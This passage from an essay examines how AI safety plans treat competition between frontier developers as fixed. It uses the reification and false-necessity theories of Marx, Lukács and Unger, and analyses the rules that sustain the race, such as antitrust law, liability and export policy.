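# Treating competition as a fact or as a fate: how to judge AI safety plans that take the race as given

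## Describing competition and endorsing it

"We cannot slow down because our competitors will not" is a common argument in debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Company executives use it about other companies, and government officials use it about other countries. It usually comes up when somebody proposes holding back a powerful AI system until researchers know how to control it or there are defences against its misuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, told Time magazine he saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are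 blazing ahead".

The argument matters most to strategists, meaning anyone who writes or defends a plan for reducing AI risk, whether inside or outside a company. Every plan tries to change some conditions and takes others as given. The conditions it takes as given are its planning constraints. Many strategists treat competition as a planning constraint. Their critics say that these strategists are treating an arrangement people made as a fact of nature, and that they end up approving of it.

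### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current models can do, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it slows down or spends more on safety while its rivals do not. An actor can overestimate this loss. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

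In a collective action problem, each party does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises a mathematical model of such a problem, in which firms may prefer a slower, safer race but find it hard to slow down alone. In the model, a firm that can convincingly commit to more caution leads its rivals to slow down too. This result comes from a model rather than from observing real companies, but it is a reason not to assume that rivals' speed is fixed.

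In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem, two parties each choose between holding back and pressing on. Each gains by pressing on whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI developers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current safety policy, argues in a post about the policy change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), that today's situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He does not regard the race as a coordination problem, although the policy itself gives a collective action problem as its reason. The disagreement matters because if every developer would rather that all slowed down, someone can design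 a deal they would sign, but a developer that wants to press on whatever the others do will not sign any deal until its incentives change.

A race to the bottom is a competition in which rivals cut their safety standards to keep up with one another, until the least careful sets the standard for all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

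In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or delays its work whatever its rivals do. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop on common terms, normally with some way to check that they have. The signatories of the July statement wanted governments to help build the tools for coordination. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not ask any company to slow down at that moment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguishes a step his company takes alone (admitting outside evaluators) from steps that need agreement among companies in democratic countries and steps that need agreement between governments worldwide. By "pacing" he means slowing progress without halting it. The claim "we cannot slow down" may be true of a unilateral pause but false of a coordinated one, so it is incomplete until the speaker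 says who "we" are and which kind of slowing they mean.

### Four uses of one sentence

A speaker who says "The Chinese won't pause" may be predicting what a government and a number of companies will do, and evidence can count for or against that prediction. By November Bessent himself was describing a new dialogue with China and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An alert channel is much less than a pause, so the prediction may still be right.

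"Our rivals will keep going" can also be a planning assumption. A developer can work out what to do if its rivals continue without believing that they could never stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) takes this approach, separating the measures that the company expects to carry out regardless of what others do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.

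Or the speaker may be offering an excuse, that nobody should blame them for going on because anyone in their place would do the same. Even a perfect forecast would not establish this claim about responsibility. Two weeks after saying that the United States could not pause, Bessent rejected the idea that government should shield AI companies from liability. "They can slow down any time they want to," he said, as quoted by Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*. The two remarks are compatible if one company slows down while others keep the country's lead, but American developers cannot all slow down without the United States slowing down. Bessent treated competition as a limit on what the government could decide, but he treated going on as a choice when discussing whether the companies were to blame.

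Finally, the speaker may approve of the competition and want to win it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples from the US government. The AI Action Plan of 2025, titled "Winning the Race", makes dominance its main goal. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system's goals don't fully match those of the people it is meant to serve.

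A text can pass through all four uses in a few lines. Consider these rewordings, each of which could pass for a restatement of the one before:

- Our main rivals will probably keep training new models this year, even if we stop.
- Our rivals will not stop.
- Nobody can stop.
- We have no choice but to go on.
- We have to win.

The first line is a forecast with a date and a degree of confidence. The second line drops both. The third changes "will not" to "cannot" and includes the speaker among the rivals, so his own decision now looks like part of the situation he faces. The fourth line is about blame and the fifth is about goals, though no new evidence has come in since the first line.

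Each move needs its own evidence. To turn a forecast into a planning constraint, a strategist needs some reason to think that nothing within the plan's reach would change what the rivals do. To use it as an excuse, a speaker also needs to show that taking part does less harm than standing aside and that they looked seriously for alternatives. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that many people building AI very fast is different from a game where going fast is each player's best selfish move. Only such a game could justify imposing large risks on other people or giving up on persuading the other players.

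Endorsing competition requires comparing its possible outcomes, which a forecast of what rivals will do does not provide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates two claims about racing to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work): that racing serves a nation's interests, and that the nation morally ought to race. If morality counts everyone's interests, the second claim holds only if that nation's victory would be much better for the world.

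### Realism, naturalization and endorsement

These uses fall into three kinds. Descriptive realism means stating competitive pressure accurately and planning around it, without approving of it or calling it permanent. Naturalization means presenting something as unchangeable when people's choices and rules sustain it. Endorsement means treating competition as good, or as a sufficient excuse for taking part in it.

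Forecasts and planning constraints are compatible with descriptive realism as long as they state when and under what conditions they hold, which often takes only a short phrase. Karnofsky writes that regulators find it easier to require what companies already do, but adds that this seems true in the present political environment and may not last. That qualification keeps the claim realist, because without it a reader could mistake a remark about the politics of early 2026 for a law of regulation.

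Naturalization and endorsement often appear together, but either can occur alone. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, finds that participants shared the assumption that AI is inevitable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, concluded from it that attempts to pause or curb the technology were unfeasible. A legislator can hold that view with regret, though the study observes that it also makes the job easier, because there is little point in legislating against what will happen anyway. The AI Action Plan comes closer to endorsement without naturalization, because it endorses the race and presents winning it as something the government must choose to do.

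*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) gives a simple way to check a text for naturalization, which is to see whether it depicts AI's development as inevitable or as something people can shape. A strategist's plan can fail this check in its premises and pass it in its recommendations, so readers have to check both.

### The charge and the answer

Critics see the race as a series of decisions, often made by the same people who call it unstoppable. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects that technology executives speak of advanced AI as "a natural force rather than a human choice", which hides the investments and infrastructure that make one future more likely than another. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to a rival that might be less careful, so caution comes to look reckless. The law professors Arbel and Tokson think the description is false as well as convenient.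 They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's advances also help its followers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Sprinting therefore sacrifices safety for a lead that will not last, and talk of a race gives developers an excuse for neglecting safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea survives because it serves companies, which would rather be free than accountable, and politicians, who like simple stories. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what exactly makes coordination difficult, since the people supposedly helpless before the race include Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who between them run much of it. On this view, a strategist who treats the race as a constraint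 excuses these people from trying to coordinate.

Strategists reply that a plan has to work in the world as it is, and that a careful developer which stops alone may leave that world more dangerous. Less careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky says that he is sad about the political environment but takes it as given. He doubts that a lone pause would even work as an alarm. He expects that for a long time developers will be unable to show that the risk from their models is low or convince the public that it is high, and a company that stopped during that period would seem to be crying wolf. He would rather have goals that are ambitious and achievable, published so that failure is embarrassing. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems where an industry-wide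 slowdown looked like an alternative, and he can imagine circumstances in which a unilateral pause would be the best option, but he rejects promising in advance to pause regardless of circumstances. Strategists can take the race as given and still want developers to be open about the danger. In 2023 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that a developer which kept going because of its rivals should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky helped develop that proposal, though he would now soften the wording.

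The two sides are partly talking about different races. Evidence that leads do not last is relevant to whether a country can win lasting dominance, but not to whether a company's customers would leave during a six-month pause. Arbel and Tokson themselves expect normal competitive pressures to continue without the race talk. The argument from interests also has limits, since a speaker's profit from a claim is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

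The opposite error is to call a real limit imaginary and plan as if it did not exist. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the US–China race began as a fiction and largely remains one. The same passage describes a real race between mostly American companies. A planner who remembered only the word "fiction" would expect that any of those companies could pause without losing much.

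Anthropic's earlier policy shows what can go wrong. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Karnofsky says the protections for the coming levels included security against state-backed thieves, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without something like a years-long pause. He felt enormous pressure within the company to declare that its models lacked the capabilities that would trigger the commitment, though he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he had argued for dropping the commitment. But his account is believable, and the same problem would arise elsewhere, because people who do not expect to keep a promise have a motive to misjudge the facts that would bring it into force.

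### Questions to put to a plan

A reader can ask six questions to judge whether a plan treats competition soundly. The questions come from existing work in social theory, political philosophy, game theory and experimental research, but the order is this reference's own, starting with the competitors and ending with the effects of describing them.

1. Who competes? "The Chinese" and "our competitors" stand for particular companies, officials and investors, whose aims may differ.
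2. Which rules sustain the competition? Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. That is a real obstacle, and one that legislators can change.
3. What is feasible? A slowdown may be unlikely because nobody is trying to bring it about, or because it would fail even if the relevant people tried. Only the second makes it infeasible.
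4. What do the numbers say? The case for going on depends on how much a developer loses by slowing down alone, how much risk it avoids, and how far its rivals would respond.
5. What does the planner contribute? A developer that cites its rivals' speed is itself a rival to them, and its releases are part of the pressure they feel.
6. What follows from describing the situation as a race? Arbel and Tokson suspect that such talk helps to produce the rivalry it reports, by making each country's investments look hostile to the other.

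## Reification and the question of who competes

Reification means treating a relation between people as a thing with a force of its own. A writer who says that "the race" forces companies to cut their safety testing is reifying, at least on the surface, because a race consists of what companies and governments do and has no power apart from their actions. The idea comes from Marxist social theory, but readers who reject Marxist economics can still use it to find out who is competing. Marx himself thought competition really does constrain every firm.

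Reification often accompanies naturalization, but either can occur alone. "The race is pushing companies to cut corners, and a treaty would stop it" reifies the race but still presents it as something people can end. "The heads of the leading AI companies will never agree on anything" names the people but treats their conduct as beyond change.

### How a relation comes to look like a thing

Karl Marx set out the idea in *Capital* (1867), in a discussion of commodities, which are goods made for sale. He seldom used the word "reification", as the scholarly entry *Reification* points out. He called it "fetishism", a term he took from religion, where people treat the products of their own minds as independent beings. The separate section on fetishism appeared only in later editions of *Capital*, according to Pilling's *Marx's 'Capital', Philosophy and Political Economy* (1980).

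A carpenter, a weaver and an ironmaster work separately and have no dealings with one another until they bring their products to market. There they learn how much of one product people will give for another. Once these ratios settle, they look like properties of the goods. In Marx's example, a ton of iron and two ounces of gold seem equal in value just as naturally as a pound of iron and a pound of gold seem equal in weight. But the ratio, unlike the weights, exists only because many people make, buy and sell goods, and it changes regardless of what any one of them wants or foresees. The producers therefore experience their own joint activity as the movement of objects, "which rule the producers instead of being ruled by them".

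Marx compares these producers with a medieval serf. The serf was less free than a carpenter with a market stall, but he knew that his own work went to his lord. Reification concerns how well people can see a relation, not how much it constrains them.

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács extended the idea beyond the market to law courts, the civil service and journalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Georg [György] Lukács* describes him as a founder of "Western Marxism" whose account of reification became a reference point for later critical theory. In *History & Class Consciousness* (1923), Lukács writes that a relation between people has a "phantom objectivity" when it has taken on the character of a thing. He argues that the laws of the market are the unconscious product of many owners acting independently. No owner can know the whole pattern, because one who did would have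 a monopoly and competition would end.

Lukács also describes the attitude that such laws encourage, which he calls contemplative. A person learns to calculate the laws' probable effects and to protect himself against accidents, as in an insurance scheme, without trying to change the process. A strategist takes this attitude if he estimates when rivals will release their next models and then fits the safety work into the time left. The attitude isn't always a mistake. A householder who insures against burglary still knows that burglars are people, and he may be right that he cannot reform them. It becomes a mistake when a planner who could affect the process never asks whether to try.

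The sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann defined reification without relying on Marx's economics. In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), they say that people reify when they take something that human activity produces for something else, such as a fact of nature or the will of a god. They distinguish this from experiencing an institution as an external fact, which everyone does. Someone who finds that he cannot ignore the tax office reifies it only if he no longer knows that people made it and can therefore remake it.

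Berger and Luckmann's example of reification is marriage, which people have explained as an imitation of divine acts, a command of natural law, a result of biological forces and a requirement of the social system. Each explanation leaves out the couples who keep the institution going by marrying. Berger and Luckmann stress that people continue to produce the social world even while they see it as given. They add that a person can also reify his own role, typically by saying "I have no choice in the matter" and blaming his position. Their examples include generals, hangmen and chairmen of the board. An AI executive who says that his company has no choice but to continue is using the same formula.

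Applied to AI developers, the process would run as follows:

1. Each developer decides when to release its next model, partly by guessing what the others will do.
2. The decisions add up to a pace that no developer chose.
3. Each developer meets that pace as an outside fact, for example when a customer leaves or an investor asks why a model is late.
4. People begin to talk about the pace as if it came from somewhere other than the developers' decisions.

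A manager who notices that customers are leaving is mistaken only if he forgets that the competitive pace he is responding to is set by decisions, some of them his own.

### Why each firm still feels a real force

Marx returns to competition in a later chapter of *Capital*, on the length of the working day. He harshly condemns English employers who worked children to exhaustion, but says their conduct does not, on the whole, depend on each employer's good or ill will. They face competition as "external coercive laws having power over every individual capitalist". His evidence includes an 1863 petition from 26 firms with potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons. The firms deplored the evils of the trade, said no agreement among manufacturers could prevent those evils, and asked for a law.

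A numerical example from Marx's chapter on productivity shows where the force comes from. Suppose that every firm in a trade makes 12 articles with a day's labour, pays 6 pence for the materials in each article and 60 pence for the day's labour, and sells each article for 12 pence. One firm then finds a method that doubles its output, and it cuts its price to 10 pence to sell twice as many articles. Marx gives the costs and the innovator's price and profit. We can work out from his figures how a rival using the old method would fare, assuming it matches the new price and sells everything it makes.

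| Situation | Articles a day | Cost of each | Price of each | Result for the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms use the old method | 12 | 11 pence | 12 pence | profit of 12 pence |
| One firm adopts the new method | 24 | 8½ pence | 10 pence | profit of 36 pence |
| A rival keeps the old method | 12 | 11 pence | 10 pence | loss of 12 pence |
| All firms use the new method | 24 | 8½ pence | 9 pence | profit of 12 pence |

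The rival has to change its method or lose money on every article. Once all the firms have changed, the price falls to 9 pence, the innovator's extra profit disappears, and every firm is back to a profit of 12 pence a day. Marx derives the prices from his theory that labour time determines value, which most economists reject, but the rival's problem follows from ordinary bookkeeping. The only causes in the table are the firms' decisions about methods and prices and the customers' preference for cheaper goods, and these are enough to ruin a firm that ignores them.

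Buyers gain in this example, paying 9 pence for what used to cost 12. In the potteries, by the owners' own account, competition kept children working long hours. Whether competition is good or bad therefore depends on what it forces firms to do, so showing that it coerces them does not settle the question.

Marx also says that the coercive laws of competition enter the individual capitalist's mind as his own motives. A factory owner under pressure to cut costs may feel that he wants to cut them. Similarly, one AI executive may say "we want to lead" and another "we are forced to keep up" when their companies are in the same position. Executives' statements about their motives are therefore weak evidence of how much pressure they face.

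Competitive pressure looks different to one firm than to all the firms together. Lukács concedes this in a footnote about the factory worker, who has to conform to a mechanical system that is already in place. The system looks independent of the worker, and Lukács calls this "fully justified" from the individual's point of view, although he expected workers organised as a class to be able to fight it. A developer considering a unilateral pause is in a similar position to the single worker. Its rivals' conduct is a fact for it, and it would gain nothing by calling that fact reified. If the developers could act together, they could decide their combined conduct.

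But a group that could act together does not always manage to. Marx describes cotton manufacturers in Blackburn who agreed to shorten working hours in their mills for a fixed period, ending in about November 1871, because the price of cotton had risen. The wealthier manufacturers, who both spun and wove, used the fall in output to expand their own business and made large profits at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it. The word "manufacturers" had covered two groups, one of which could profit from the other's restraint. Anyone designing a coordinated pause for AI developers would need to know whether some signatories could profit in the same way.

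People can therefore sustain competition and also be coerced by it. Palermo (2017) makes both claims in *Competition*. He objects to economists who use competition to explain other things but treat it as a natural form of human interaction that needs no explanation, and he keeps Marx's view that it is an external coercive law. His criticism of non-Marxist economics is too broad, since economists who study cartels do ask what makes firms compete or stop competing. But he is right that a theory that starts from competition cannot explain how competition came about.

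### A test for missing actors

The theory suggests a way to test a text. A reader looks for the places where "the race", "the market" or "competition" makes something happen, and asks whether the writer has named the people or organisations that act, what they decide, and what they stand to gain or lose. Here are two invented sentences about the same company:

- "The race has cut the time available for safety testing to three weeks."
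- "Our directors cut safety testing from eight weeks to three, because they expect a rival to release a similar model in June and think that some of our largest customers would switch to it."

The sentence about the race doesn't mention anyone making a decision. The word "available" makes time sound like a supply that has run low. A reader cannot tell whether the directors, the engineers or the investors wanted a shorter test, and so doesn't know whom to ask for reasons. The reader cannot even tell that somebody chose three weeks and could have chosen differently.

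The sentence about the directors names them as the people who decided on the cut. It also mentions a rival that will choose its own release date, customers who will choose between products, and the company's interest in keeping those customers. A reader can now check the reasoning. How good is the evidence for June? Have the customers said they would leave, or do the directors just assume it? Would longer contracts keep them for another five weeks? Would the rival also prefer to wait, and would competition law let the two companies discuss it?

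The longer sentence may describe pressure that is just as strong. If the customers really would leave, the directors face a serious loss, and the reader now understands it better. Naming the actors makes a claim easier to check, but the claim could still be false. Directors who wanted to release early for some other reason might invent the threat from the rival.

"China will not slow down" is a harder case, because "China" does refer to an actor of a sort. The Chinese government can sign an agreement or order companies to stop training, so "China" is reasonable shorthand in a sentence about a treaty. It is poor shorthand in a sentence about when the next Chinese model will come out, because a company such as DeepSeek normally decides that. A useful rule is to break a name down until it refers to somebody who could make the decision under discussion, which is impossible with "the technology"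 or "history".

The reader should apply the test to a whole text, because writers need shorthand. A plan with "race" in its title passes if it explains ten pages later which companies it means, what they are trying to gain and which of their decisions it is meant to influence. A developer's plan that describes three rivals in detail but never mentions the developer's own releases has left out an actor, whether or not the developer is morally responsible for its share of the pressure.

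### Objections to the test

Critics can object that reification is too broad a concept for any evidence to count against it. Lukács finds it in factory work, law, bureaucracy, journalism, marriage, economics and philosophy, and he says that thinkers who respond to the reified world with ecstasy, resignation or despair all leave it unchanged. If every response fits the theory, it is hard to say what would refute it. Westerman, in *The Reification of Consciousness*, observes that admirers of Lukács's book criticise it for the same theory they take from it.

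The test avoids the problem by making a much smaller claim. Two readers can go through the same plan, mark each place where an abstraction is described as acting, look for the missing names elsewhere in the text and compare their results. They will disagree about some sentences, but many texts will clearly pass and others will clearly fail. The smaller claim also means that the test reveals little about capitalism or even about the writer's mind. Berger and Luckmann define reification as a form of consciousness, and someone can write "the race demands speed" while knowing which executives are demanding it. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the writer who is meant, but it doesn't establish that the writer thinks of the race as an agent.

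A second complaint is that all social science relies on abstraction. No economist could explain inflation by listing every shopkeeper who raised a price, and it would be unfair to demand that kind of detail from a safety plan. Berger and Pullberg partly answer this in *Reification and the Sociological Critique of Consciousness*. They accept that sociology deals with realities that people take as given, but they say it must also study how those realities came to be given. They also recall that Marx accused the philosopher Hegel of confusing reification with objectivity as such. A reader who objected to every abstract noun would make the same mistake.

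Abstraction is harmless when the writer, or a reader with the writer's help, can restate it in terms of people and decisions. The prisoner's dilemma is highly abstract and names no real person, but it meets this standard because it specifies the players, their choices and what each player gains from every combination of choices. "Competitive pressure" also meets it, as long as the writer makes clear whose expected loss the term refers to.

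Marx's own prose contains both good and bad examples. He writes that capital is reckless of the health of the labourer, which makes capital sound like a person, but in footnotes to the same passage he cites the 26 potteries and the two groups of Blackburn manufacturers. Palermo writes that the development of competition shapes society according to "capital's needs", leaving the reader to work out whose needs these are. Critics of reification fail the test as easily as the people they criticise, so there is good reason to apply it to attacks on a safety plan as well as to the plan.

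The most practical objection is that naming the actors does not weaken the competitive pressure on them. A developer that has read all of this literature will still lose the same customers if it releases late. Marx accepted this point, comparing the discovery of what lies behind the value of commodities to the discovery that air is a mixture of gases, which left the atmosphere unchanged. He thought the appearance would vanish only when people regulated production together according to a plan, which would take a long and painful development. Descriptions sometimes do change what they describe, because rivals react to being called rivals, but that needs separate evidence.

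Once people name the actors, they know whom to approach. The Staffordshire potters concluded that they could not solve the problem by agreement among themselves, so they asked for legislation. The small employers in Blackburn turned to their workers. Unlike them, an AI company that says "the race leaves us no choice" has not specified whether it needs its rivals, customers, investors or a government to act differently.

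Knowing whom to approach doesn't establish that they can help. Katja Grace's list of the people who run much of the AI race passes the test easily, but it leaves open whether those people could make an agreement and keep it. In the early history of factory law, the mill owners, the children and the members of Parliament were all easy to name. Yet Marx reports that Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them, and that children went on working through the night. To show that a different outcome was possible, a critic would have had to say which rules and means of enforcement could produce it. Roberto Unger's work on false necessity starts from that problem.

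## False necessity and the rules that sustain competition

The Brazilian legal philosopher Roberto Mangabeira Unger argues in his three-volume work *Politics* (1987) that people keep mistaking the institutions they happen to have for the only ones that could work. He calls this mistake false necessity, which is also the title of the central volume. Unger wanted to replace both Marxism and social democracy, but readers can use his method without adopting that goal. The method is to ask what holds an arrangement in place and who could change it.

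### Contexts and routines

Unger separates a society's formative context from its formed routines. The formative context is the institutions and assumptions that people seldom fight about, and the routines are the conflicts and bargains that go on within it. Competition between parties for votes is a routine, while the constitution and the voting system are part of the context. According to the historian Perry Anderson's *Roberto Unger and the Politics of Empowerment* (1989), Unger includes divided government, near-absolute property rights, official supervision of business and factory-style organisation of work in the context of the rich Western countries.

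Unger says that these pieces arrived separately and did not have to end up together. In the eighteenth century, propertied men designed constitutions to keep politics in the hands of people like themselves. A century later those constitutions had to accommodate mass parties, which their designers had not planned for. The big corporation came to dominate private property later still, after people had fought hard against it. People now see the result as a single package called "the market economy" or "democracy".

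In the AI industry, release dates, price cuts and funding rounds are routines. The context includes company law, antitrust law (the law against agreements that restrict competition), export rules and the belief that a country's power depends on leading in AI. A developer that brings a release forward acts within this context, while a legislature that makes developers pay for the harm their models cause changes it.

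### Why Unger rejects both Marxism and mainstream social science

Unger's main target is what he calls deep-structure theory. Zhiyuan Cui, in his *Introduction* to an abridged edition of *Politics*, says that such theories make three moves:

1. They distinguish a society's framework from the routines inside it.
2. They treat the framework as one example of a general type, such as capitalism, which comes as an indivisible whole.
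3. They look for laws that fix which types are possible, or the order in which they must appear.

Unger keeps the distinction between framework and routines and rejects the rest. If capitalism were indivisible, people could only replace all of it or manage it as it stands. In *Overthrowing the Dictatorship of No Alternatives* (2024), Unger calls this an illusion and says that real structural change is almost always fragmentary. A critic who says the AI race will last as long as capitalism does has ruled out, without investigating, the possibility that changing one rule would reduce the pressure to race.

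He also criticizes social science that studies only the routines. While a framework stays the same, researchers can forget its influence because it is present in every case they compare. A study of how different groups vote under one electoral system can be accurate and still reveal nothing about the system. Similarly, an analyst could predict the next AI release from the dates of earlier ones and be right for years. The method would fail when a new law changed the developers' incentives, and it could not have predicted the law's effects.

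Unger says two errors keep people from seeing alternatives. One is institutional fetishism, which means equating an abstract idea, such as a market economy, with one detailed version of it. His example is the belief that Western property law expresses the logic of markets. He replies that property is a bundle of separate rights, which the law can divide among several holders without abolishing markets. Goldstein (1989), in *The Limits of Politics*, applies the idea to Canada, which adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. He thinks Canadians welcomed the Charter because it seemed the natural next step in the progress of rights, although it was modeled on a type of document from the late eighteenth century. People make the same error about AI if they assume that any safety agreement would end competition between developers. Companies that agreed on how long to test a model could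 still compete on its price and quality.

Structure fetishism is the belief that nobody can change how open a framework is to revision. Someone who holds it can admit that people made every institution and still conclude that all frameworks are equally binding, so the most anyone can do is pick one and play by its rules. Unger answers that frameworks differ. Hereditary castes in ancient India, for example, were much harder to challenge from within than social classes are today. He considers a framework more open when there is less distance between the ordinary activities that maintain it and the activities that change it. A strategist who can't remove a rule may therefore still be able to make it easier to revise. If an export control lapses after three years unless renewed, officials have to reconsider it, whereas one without an end date can stay in force because nobody reviews it.

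### The cycle of reform and retreat

Unger's example of a framework is economic policy in the rich democracies after the Second World War. In Anderson's summary, a reforming government tries to guide investment and redistribute income. This sets off fights over wages, prices rise, and businesses lose confidence. A later government restores market freedom and controls spending, until reformers return to power and the cycle starts again. Sunstein, a legal scholar, says people in such a politics argue over marginal shares without questioning the context that limits their choices.

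Unger, in *Illusions of Necessity in the Economic Order* (1978), explained how sensible conduct could produce inflation. Unions undermined national policies to restrain pay by defending the customary differences between groups' wages. Managers widened their profit margins to protect themselves against uncertainty. Governments facing powerful groups were tempted to pay for programmes by means other than open taxation. Each group had good reasons for what it did, and none could stop prices rising by changing its own behaviour. Officials came to feel helpless. In Unger's view, they were right that their usual tools had failed, but wrong to take this as proof that no other arrangement could work.

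The example is weakened by the fact that the cycle did not last. Inflation in most rich countries fell in the 1980s and stayed low for decades, without anything like the reconstruction Unger proposed. By 2024 Unger himself was writing that social democrats had been giving up the national wage deals that sustained the old pattern. Although he was a critic of false necessity, he had exaggerated how firmly the framework held.

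Safety planning can fall into a similar cycle. Suppose a developer writes a new plan each year. Congress is unlikely to change antitrust law within twelve months, so the developer takes the law as given in each plan. That assumption is correct each year, but after five years nobody at the company has begun to work for a change that might have taken three.

### An inventory of sustaining rules

A reader can use Unger's argument to test any claim that competition leaves no choice. The test is to list the rules and arrangements that produce the pressure, then ask who could change each one, what they would give up by doing so, and how soon they could do it. The table does this for an American AI developer. The times are rough judgements, and a reader who knows more about a particular rule should correct them.

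| Arrangement | How it adds to the pressure | Who could change it | Main cost of changing it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' claims | Investors may withhold money or replace directors if the developer falls behind | The developer and its investors, by contract; legislatures, through company law | Capital becomes more expensive | Months for a contract, years for company law |
| Liability law | A developer that does not pay for harm to outsiders saves money by hurrying | Courts and legislatures | Some useful products arrive late or never | Two to five years |
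| Antitrust limits | Rivals that agree to slow down together risk a lawsuit | Congress; courts, by interpreting the law | Companies may use an exemption to raise prices or keep out newcomers | One to five years |
| Export policy | A smaller lead over foreign rivals makes any delay more costly | The US government, often without a new law | Lost sales and worse relations with other countries | Months |
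| Lack of verification | Nobody can be sure that a rival has really stopped | Developers, researchers and governments together | Inspectors may learn commercial or military secrets | Months for outside evaluators, years for international inspection |

Legislation alone can change only some of the arrangements that sustain competition. Legislators can change antitrust law by voting, but the lack of verification is partly a technical problem, and no vote can produce a reliable way to detect a secret training run. Stronger liability law is also limited, because a company cannot pay damages greater than everything it owns. The threat of liability therefore slows the company down less than the size of the possible harm would suggest.

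Export policy can also have opposing effects. Tighter controls on AI chips may slow Chinese developers and so give American companies more time. But they may also convince the Chinese government that it has to catch up no matter what, which would make a later agreement harder. A strategist who lists export policy needs to say which effect they expect to be larger.

### One claim worked through

Suppose an American developer refuses to delay a new model by six months and gives the reason found in the July 2026 employees' statement, that companies are under pressure not to slow down alone.

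Part of the pressure comes from customers, who can switch to a rival's model. Hardly anyone would want a law to stop them, so the developer is right to take this pressure as given. Investors are different, because the developer negotiates with them directly. Before the next funding round, it could ask them to agree to accept a delay for safety reasons. If it has never asked, it doesn't know how much of the pressure from investors is fixed.

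The word "alone" raises an antitrust issue. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) describes a lawsuit that four subscribers to AI services filed in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They claim the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down and the heads of the three other companies' AI work publicly agreed with him. The plaintiffs, who hope to represent subscribers nationwide, say slower progress would give customers less for their money. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, although its signatories were asking for government help.

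The plaintiffs do not object to a company that decides by itself to slow down. But if they are right about the law, developers may not agree to slow down together, even though such an agreement would keep a developer that slows down from losing ground to its rivals. The law would then be responsible for some of the pressure against slowing down alone.

Filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that the conduct is illegal, and a court could find that four executives who praise the same proposal in public have not made an agreement. But companies' lawyers have to consider the risk before any court rules, and others besides the plaintiffs saw it. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, reports that American specialists in competition law feared a collective slowdown could count as an illegal agreement.

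How firmly antitrust law constrains a plan depends on who is making the plan and over what period. A developer that must decide this winter whether to release a model in March cannot rewrite the law, and would be reckless to plan as if it could. The Justice Department has more room, since it can say that it will not challenge certain safety talks. Amodei asked for something of this kind when he wrote that the government should mediate such talks or "at least enable" them. But a promise from the department would not stop private subscribers from suing. Congress could prevent those suits by passing an exemption within five years that covers joint decisions about testing and the timing of training, excludes prices, and expires unless Congress renews it.

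Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. The danger he describes is real, because under the exemption companies could call a delay a safety measure when its purpose was to protect their profits. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish their agreements and letting an outside body reject them, though each safeguard would slow the process.

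An exemption would not be enough by itself, since developers would still need a way to check on one another. Changing one rule may have no visible effect while the other obstacles remain, which is a reason to work on several at once, starting with those that take longest.

Five years may also be too long. A strategist who expects the most dangerous models within two years can reasonably treat antitrust law as fixed for that period, but the plan should state the period and the reason for it. After going through the list, the developer could replace "we cannot slow down" with a more exact claim: "We expect to lose about a fifth of our customers if we delay alone this year. Our lawyers advise against a joint delay under present law, and we have asked Congress to change it." The figure is invented, but a real developer could supply its own and let others check it.

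### How loose is the framework?

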